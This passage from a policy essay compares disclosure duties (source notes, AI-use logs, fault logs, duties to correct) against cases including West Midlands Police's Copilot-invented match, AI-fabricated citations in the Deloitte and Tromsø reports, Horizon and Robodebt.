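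The College of Policing has since produced a roughly ten-minute online course for all forces. In it, the College tells staff to check Copilot's output and forbids them to use Copilot for evidential material without specific approval. It is unclear whether an intelligence document for a safety advisory group counts as evidential, since it is not meant for a court.

### Deloitte, Tromsø and the White House

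Three other cases from 2025 began with references that did not exist.

Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that automates penalties for jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other requirements. The department wanted to know, among other things, whether the software followed the law. After the department published the report in July, Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, found that the report cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from the judgment in Deanna Amato's Robodebt case. A corrected version in October disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used a generative AI model, GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee.

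The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. That may be true, because a reviewer can reach a sound conclusion about software and still include a bad footnote. But the report was supposed to give independent assurance about whether an automated system was lawful, and readers could not tell which parts of the legal analysis a person had done. They still could not tell after the October disclosure, which named the model but did not identify the passages it had helped to produce.

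In March 2025, the municipality of Tromsø, in northern Norway, was consulting on a plan to close schools when it emerged that 11 of the 18 sources in its supporting document could not be found. One was a book attributed to Thomas Nordahl, an education professor who had not written it. The municipality's chief executive admitted within days that staff had used AI and had not checked its output well enough, and the municipality put the plan on hold. Councillors had not yet voted, so parents could still influence the decision.

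In May 2025 a US presidential commission published a report on children's health that was to be the basis for a national strategy. The news site NOTUS found that seven studies cited in the report did not exist. *The Washington Post* then found that some web addresses in the references contained a tag that OpenAI's software adds to citations. The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues", and officials corrected the references without saying whether anyone had used AI. That explanation was a misdescription, even if the press secretary believed it, because citing studies that do not exist is not a formatting issue.

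All three errors were found because references are easy to check. Anyone can search for a book by Nordahl, but a resident of Birmingham could not easily check how many people Maccabi fans had thrown into a river. Counting cases with false references will therefore miss documents in which AI supplied plausible claims without citations.

### Which records would settle the question

The simplest remedy is a note of sources, kept with the draft, that shows where each claim came from and who checked it. For the West Ham match, it might have read, "Copilot, 5 September. Nothing in the national football system. Not checked with West Ham." Any senior officer who read that would have had a reason to telephone the club. The missing entry alone did not prove that the match was fictitious, because the system also had nothing on Maccabi's real visits to Chelsea and Stoke, where no incidents had been recorded.

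Staff have to keep a note of sources for it to be of use, and West Midlands Police had a wider problem with records. *Internal Audit Annual Report 2025/26*, by the force's head of internal audit (Joyce, 2026), identified the quality of record keeping as a common root cause of weaknesses across the force and gave information governance the lowest of four ratings.

Employers can configure workplace AI tools to log who asked what, when, and what the tool answered, so the record does not depend on the author's memory or honesty. If West Midlands Police had such a log, searching it for "West Ham" could have given Guildford the right answer before he returned to Parliament. The log could also have shown which claims about Amsterdam came from Copilot, which the missing handwritten notes could not. Kent Police warns staff in its Copilot policy that the force may have to disclose data they create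 with the tool.

A log is useful only if the organisation keeps it long enough and someone thinks to search it. If the force had deleted entries after 60 days, the entry for 5 September would have disappeared in early November, before Kohler asked his first question. A log records only AI use through the employer's accounts, so an empty one doesn't prove that nobody used AI. Logs also don't show what staff did with an answer. The intelligence manager might have asked the AI about West Ham, disbelieved the reply and found the same claim on a website.

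Readers never see the log, but a declaration in the document itself would tell them about any use of AI. It has to be specific. Readers will learn to ignore "AI may have assisted with this report" because it is true of so much office work. "Copilot supplied the fixture history, which we have not verified" would have given the advisory group something to question. But the silver commander could have signed a declaration that the document contained no AI material, believing it to be true, so authors would need to ask the colleagues who supplied their information. A note of sources would make that much easier.

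### Why a detector would not have helped

Software that claims to recognise AI-written text needs no cooperation from the author, but early detectors were unreliable. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers. Newer detectors are much more accurate, but when most documents contain no AI-written text, even a small error rate can make many of the flags wrong.

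Suppose a government tests 1,000 reports, 50 of them written by AI. A detector that catches 90% of the AI-written reports and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 45 correctly and 19 wrongly, so about 30% of the flags would be false. A manager could reasonably treat a flag as a reason to ask for someone's notes, but not as proof of misconduct.

Even a perfect AI-text detector would have been little use in Birmingham, because it examines wording and the problem was a factual error. The silver commander may have written the sentence about West Ham unaided, in which case the detector would have correctly classified it as human-written.

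## Which disclosure rules would have exposed each case

A list of sources might have kept the invented West Ham match out of the police's evidence, but it would not have helped the sub-postmasters, who needed Fujitsu's fault records. We can test seven possible disclosure duties against the six main cases to see which would have helped whom.

| Duty | What the public body would have to do |
|---|---|
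| Account of the steps | Publish each step of the decision, stating whether software or a person carries it out and by what rule |
| List of who can alter | List every role, including a supplier's, whose holders can change a record or result |
| Legal basis | Publish the law it relies on and the legal advice it has received |
| Override and error counts | Publish how many results staff change and how many prove wrong on an independent check |
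| Known-faults log | Keep a dated list of errors and show it to anyone in a dispute with the body |
| Notice with the calculation | Send the affected person the data, sums and assumptions behind the decision |
| Duty to correct | Correct a false or materially incomplete statement once anyone in the body knows about it, with penalties for failing to |

The next table shows what would have happened if each duty had applied from the start and officials had obeyed it. "Yes" means that the disclosure would have let someone who did not know the truth recognise the main false account. "Partly" means that it would have given them a clue or exposed a smaller error. The dates show when this could have happened.

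| Duty | Horizon | Dutch benefits | Robodebt | 2020 grades | Aged care | West Midlands Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account of the steps | No | Partly, 2016 | Yes, 2015 | Already published | Yes, 2025 | No |
| List of who can alter | Yes, 2007 | Partly | No | Yes, August | Yes, 2025 | No |
| Legal basis | No | Yes, 2017 | Yes, 2015 | Already published | Partly | No |
| Override and error counts | Partly | Partly | Yes, 2015 | Partly | Partly | No |
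| Known-faults log | Yes, 2007 | No | Yes, 2017 | Yes, June | Partly | No |
| Notice with the calculation | Partly | Partly | Yes, 2015 | Yes, August | Yes, 2025 | Yes, October 2025 |
| Duty to correct | Yes, 2013 | Yes, 2017 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| When the truth came out | December 2019 | April 2019 to October 2020 | November 2019 | August 2020 | October 2026 | January 2026 |

Several entries are debatable, but no duty would have exposed all six cases. The notice to the affected person comes closest.

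### Horizon and the Dutch benefits

Lee Castleton could have used a faults log in his case, which he lost in January 2007, nearly 13 years before the High Court published its list of Horizon's bugs. The log would have given the judge a reason to ask which faults Fujitsu had ruled out, though it would not have proved that a bug caused his losses. At Seema Misra's trial in 2010, an up-to-date log would have included the bug that Fujitsu and the Post Office were discussing that autumn.

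The log would have needed to include unexplained complaints as well as diagnosed bugs. The fault behind the £24,000 shortfall at Dalmellington existed for five years before anyone recognised it, so a list of known bugs would have omitted it and might have reassured a court.

If Castleton had been given a list of who could alter branch accounts, he would have learned of Fujitsu's access more than eight years before Richard Roll described it on television. But the list would have had to be based on the permissions staff actually held, which were broader than Fujitsu's internal documents allowed.

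An explanation of the system's steps would not have helped Castleton, because it would have described double-entry bookkeeping accurately but left out the bugs.

The duty to correct would have mattered from July 2013, when Simon Clarke warned about the undisclosed bugs. People already convicted didn't learn of his advice until more than seven years later. The Post Office broke the duty to disclose that it already had as a prosecutor, so another duty would have needed a penalty and someone outside the organisation to enforce it.

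In the Dutch case, an account of the steps would have listed nationality among the model's indicators by March 2016, the earliest date for which the regulator could confirm its use. That was three years before the tax authority admitted that its denial had been incomplete. The account would have done little for the Eindhoven parents, because officials rather than the model stopped their benefits.

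A rule requiring the tax authority to publish its legal advice would have helped the families more. In March 2017, rather than October 2020, MPs would have read the memo in which Sandra Palmen, the authority's own lawyer, advised it to compensate the families. This would probably not have ended the all-or-nothing recoveries in other cases, because the highest administrative court upheld them until October 2019.

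If the notice had included the calculation, a mother would have seen that she had lost the whole benefit over a missing €500, but for years the courts would have rejected her objection to that rule. To expose the group investigations, the authority would also have had to explain in the notice why it had picked her. Officials knew the reason in the Eindhoven case, but when the model selected a file, they did not know why.

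The duty to correct would have applied to the authority's false letter of July 2017. The letter's writers may not have known it was false, so the duty has to bind anyone in the organisation who knows the truth, such as the staff who worked with the scorecards, and not just the person who signs.

### Robodebt

Most of the duties would have exposed Robodebt, some of them before it began. Suppose the government had been required to publish the scheme's steps, and the section of the Social Security Act that Human Services had cited for averaging, when Cabinet approved the scheme in March 2015. A welfare lawyer could have looked up the section and seen the problem more than four and a half years before the government stopped relying on averaging alone.

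Publishing the legal advice would have been more direct, but officials who expect publication may stop asking for written advice or leave it as a draft. Social Services never asked for a final version of Clayton Utz's 2018 opinion, even though no rule required it to publish the advice. A rule requiring departments to cite a section of an Act would be harder to avoid, and a department that can't cite one should know that it may lack legal authority.

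A rule requiring the department to publish error counts would have made public its 2014 comparison of averaged debts with manually calculated ones. Requiring debt notices to show the calculation would have let Leah see the error without a lawyer, because her notice would have listed $1,000 beside each of 26 fortnights, including the 13 when she had no job.

The scheme continued even after some of this became public. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, writes that some successful tribunal applicants knew by February 2017 that a crude form of automation had produced the debts, and that every interested Australian knew by March 2018. But the details of the method remained unclear even to Peter Hanks and the legal aid lawyers in the Federal Court cases. A faults log that included tribunal defeats would have helped from mid-2017, because each new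 appellant could have cited the rulings that Human Services was treating as one-offs.

A duty to correct earlier statements would have saved less time. If Renée Leon had corrected her assurance to the Ombudsman when she received contrary advice in March 2019, he would have learned the truth about eight months before the government changed its policy.

### The exam grades and aged care

Ofqual published its grading formula on results day, so a rule requiring it to disclose the steps would only have brought publication forward. If it had released the full method in July, as MPs had asked, statisticians would have had a few more weeks to examine it. A rule requiring a log of known faults would have been more useful to pupils. Ofqual knew by June that the model could give very able pupils at schools with weak past results grades that were too low, and publishing this would have given those schools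 two months to prepare evidence.

A list of who could alter results would have contradicted the claim that no automated decision-making took place, because nobody on it was responsible for judging, after the model ran, whether an individual student deserved the grade it produced. The list would have gained only a few days, though, because the government abandoned the grades on 17 August.

For aged care, the same list needs only two lines: the assessor cannot change the level of ongoing support, and neither can the delegate. If the department had attached that list to the rules it sent to Parliament, members of the scrutiny committee could have objected before the launch in November 2025. Monique Ryan raised the point in the House the following February. Joan would have learned this from a notice with her first decision, and she would also have seen the weights that the rules omit if she had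 been given the calculation.

A duty to correct would be hard to use against Sam Rae's answer to Ryan, because the answer was literally true and the dispute would be about whether what it omitted was material. I think it was, since Ryan had asked about overrides, but a minister could defend the answer for months.

Override and error counts would only partly have helped here, because the launch left no overrides of the level to count.

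### The match against West Ham

Most of the duties are written for cases where there is a system to describe. Even if West Midlands Police had published a complete and accurate account of how it used computers, it could still have told the advisory group about a match that never took place.

The notice is the exception, if we treat the police's evidence as the equivalent of a calculation. Maccabi Tel Aviv had an interest in the decision and knew whom it had played. If the police had had to send the club the document of 23 October 2025, it could have told them that the West Ham match was fictitious, possibly before the advisory group met the next day. About eleven weeks later, Craig Guildford told MPs the truth. The club could also have disputed the claims about its fans in Amsterdam, although the police might have discounted its word on those.

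Guildford's letter about Copilot came six weeks after his first denial. The duty to correct could have prevented some or all of that delay, but only if the staff who knew about Copilot had noticed that his answer was wrong.

### Britain's proposed duty of candour

A duty to correct, with penalties, is close to becoming law in Britain for some kinds of investigation. It is part of the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law after the 1989 stadium crush that killed 97 Liverpool fans and that police tried to blame on the crowd. MPs approved the bill unanimously on 14 July 2026, and the Lords were then expecting to finish with it within weeks (Lawless, 2026, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*). UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026) lists the Lords' first main debate for 1 September. A PoliticsHome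 opinion piece, *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough* (2026), was still discussing the bill on 29 October, and it does not appear to have become law by early December.

The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) set out a two-stage duty to help inquiries. Public bodies and officials must first tell an inquiry if they have relevant information. When its chair directs them to help, they must provide the information, point out what is particularly significant and correct any errors or omissions, without favouring their own position. The head of the organisation must take all reasonable steps to see that it complies. Someone who breaks the duty could go to prison for up to two years if they meant to obstruct the inquiry or, in the second stage, were reckless about whether they would.

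The duty also covers some private suppliers. The ministry's example is a company whose defective software harms the public in an event like the Horizon scandal. A supplier in Fujitsu's position would therefore have its own duty of candour, separate from its client's.

But under the bill as it reached the Lords, the duty applies only to public inquiries and investigations into deaths. It would not have covered the Post Office's false account of Horizon in ordinary trials, Guildford's false account to a Commons committee, or Ofqual's assurance to a data protection regulator. It would have applied at the Horizon inquiry, but by then the High Court had already established the main facts.

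Ministers could extend the duty by regulation to other investigations, including regulatory ones. In January, Public Law Project's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026) urged MPs to apply it to officials under investigation by an ombudsman. The government now plans to include "key ombudsman investigations", according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)*. Ministers would therefore decide whether a British equivalent of the 2017 Robodebt investigation counts as "key".

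The bill would also make it a crime to mislead the public intentionally or recklessly. The Ministry of Justice explains that the act must involve significant or repeated dishonesty about a matter of significant public concern, cause or risk harm, and depart significantly from the proper exercise of the person's functions. A reasonable person would also have to consider it seriously improper.

This offence would be most relevant to formal statements like the Post Office's denial in 2015 that anyone could edit branch transactions. Prosecutors would still have to prove dishonesty, which is difficult when the technicians know the truth but the press office writes the statement. The offence would not fit Guildford's case well, because MPs found that he had not meant to mislead them. It would probably not cover Boris Johnson's "mutant algorithm" remark either, because the ministry intends to allow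 for unprepared comments in public debate.

The offence also excludes members of both Houses of Parliament. The Green peer Baroness Jones of Moulsecoomb challenged the exclusion in a Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026). But the bill's definition of a public authority includes ministers, so they could commit the offence as ministers.

### Would Australia catch another Robodebt?

Terry Carney, who explained in 2018 why the Robodebt debts had no legal proof behind them, has tested Australia's later reforms by imagining a new welfare scheme with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality. Carney asks whether people would discover the automation, whether they could get a decision reviewed, whether one successful review would help everyone else, and whether the government would then fix the scheme.

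Australia's new privacy duty might reveal that an agency uses automation, but not how the automation works. People can request documents under freedom of information law only if they suspect the system exists. Even then, details in Cabinet documents remain exempt, because the government rejected the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendation to end that exemption.

Review is now easier to use, and a department can no longer hide tribunal defeats as it did in 2017, but few people seek review. Carney calculates that roughly 400 of Robodebt's 794,000 debts, or only about one in 2,000, reached an external tribunal. This is his strongest evidence because it counts what people did rather than predicting what they would do. Clearer notices would presumably have led more people to appeal, since the originals hid the income averaging. But even with ten times as many appeals to a tribunal, 1,990 of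 every 2,000 debts would not have reached one.

On the third question, the reforms are an improvement. The new Administrative Review Tribunal's leaders can refer a problem that affects many people to ministers, the head of the department or an advisory council, and the department has three months to report what it has done. The first referral concerned wages earned across two benefit periods, which Centrelink's computers had been allocating wrongly. The council declined to hold an inquiry, but the department suspended recovery of the debts fairly promptly. The new law does not guarantee that a department will fix a problem.

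Reports may also come too slowly. At Robodebt's rate of 20,000 cases a week, some 260,000 new cases could arise during a three-month wait for a report. Carney concludes that individuals now have adequate ways to correct decisions made about them, but that Australia still relies too much on them to complain. He wants a regulator with enforcement powers that looks for harm without waiting for complaints.

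His scheme is hypothetical, and after Robodebt a government might be more cautious than he assumes, but he also has a real example. Parliament changed the law in April 2022 to let officials choose whether to cancel certain jobseekers' payments. The software kept cancelling them as before, and the tribunal did not detect the problem. The employment department took ten months to pause the penalties after recognising it.

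### Three ways a duty can fail

Most disclosure duties require officials to describe their own system, which is little use if they are hiding something. Australia's Ombudsman discovered the missing Robodebt advice by comparing officials' statements with another document, and the Dutch regulator discovered the tax authority's first falsehood in the same way. Watchdogs therefore need the power to demand original documents from several organisations and to share what they receive. But this power would not have been enough in Australia in 2017, because the Ombudsman got the adverse advice and kept his concerns out of his report. A watchdog should also have to publish its conclusion on whether a scheme is lawful, or explain why it has not reached one.

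An independent auditor can test a system directly instead of relying on anyone's description of it. An auditor who entered Leah's wages into the Robodebt software would have seen it produce a $6,500 debt for someone who owed nothing. Carney favours a body, proposed by the legal scholars Benedict Sheehy and Yee-Fui Ng, that would review individual cases and continually check that systems work as intended. Horizon would have been harder to audit this way, since a tester would have found the Dalmellington bug only by happening to enter the particular sequence of log-outs and key presses that triggered it.

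For Horizon, access for opposing experts worked better. Jason Coyne could count how often Fujitsu's staff had used their most powerful permissions because he saw records that individual sub-postmasters could not. But the sub-postmasters needed a group action to pay for that work, and some of the error records arrived only after the trial. A right of access would need a deadline for handing over records and public funding for defendants like Castleton.

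Ofqual's case is different because publishing more documents would not have helped. An organisation can publish everything about a system and still describe it wrongly in law. The ICO could have avoided repeating Ofqual's legal conclusion by asking who could change a grade after the model produced it, and what that person looked at. Officials can argue for years about whether a decision is "solely automated", but they would find it much harder to mislead on those two factual questions without lying.

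Third, a public body may not know the facts it should disclose. Guildford could not disclose the use of Copilot while he believed that the police had used Google, and the Post Office could not list a bug that Fujitsu had not found. Where a computer has recorded what happened, logs are the best remedy, provided that someone has to search them before replying. A duty to make reasonable checks would have applied to Guildford from 1 December, when Paul Kohler first asked whether the police had used AI. There may be no record of an undiagnosed fault to search for, so the faults log should also include complaints.

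### What disclosure costs

Carney wants Australia to publish every algorithm used in welfare and give people the code on request. If a supplier refuses to allow this, he thinks the government should build its own system or replace the old one. He also rejects lighter rules for low-risk systems, because small errors add up. The wage allocation fault looked trivial in any one fortnight, but it produced at least 100,000 wrong payments.

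The case for unlimited publication holds for formulas that set what someone receives or owes. Nobody could have cheated Robodebt by learning that it divided annual income by 26. Unlimited publication is harder to defend for models that choose whom to investigate, because if a fraud model flags claims above £900, a fraudster who knows this can claim £890.

Agencies can still disclose a good deal without giving fraudsters much help. Applicants can't easily change their age or nationality, so telling the public that a model uses them gives fraudsters little help and lets others object. The number of people flagged is also much less useful to a fraudster than the threshold for flagging them. An agency could publish that number and the types of data used, and show the exact weights to an auditor or a court. The Dutch state lost the SyRI case partly because it would not show the weights even to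 the judges.

Security justifies similar limits. A list of who can alter records could help an attacker if it named individual accounts, but Castleton needed only a general description, such as "about 30 support staff at the supplier" (an invented figure). If a flaw would let outsiders break in, an organisation could also fix it before disclosing it. The Dalmellington bug would not have let outsiders in, and keeping faults like it secret protects only the supplier's reputation. The British bill applies the duty of candour to the intelligence services but, as Lawless notes, gives them a secure process for sensitive disclosures.

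How much work disclosure takes depends on whether the software already holds the information. Robodebt had calculated the figures for Leah's 26 fortnights, so printing them would have taken almost no extra work. Retrieving Horizon's full audit data for every correction would have been expensive, so a sensible rule would follow the High Court's reasoning and require it only for serious disputes and prosecutions. Too much disclosure can also overwhelm the recipient. The Ministry of Justice expects that in something as large as the Covid-19 Inquiry, it could be impractical for every official with relevant information to come forward, so the chair may limit who has to.

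Some notices go unread, like the many Robodebt letters that went unanswered or to old addresses. Carney argues that a notice should arrive early enough for the person to act on it, come again when they gain a right of appeal, and be clear to people with limited English or literacy. He also points out that nobody has yet researched which notices people can use.

However, a notice can be worth sending even if it doesn't reach everyone. If one person in Leah's position had taken her list of 26 fortnights to a legal centre or a newspaper in 2015, staff there could have recognised the same mistake in the next letter they saw.
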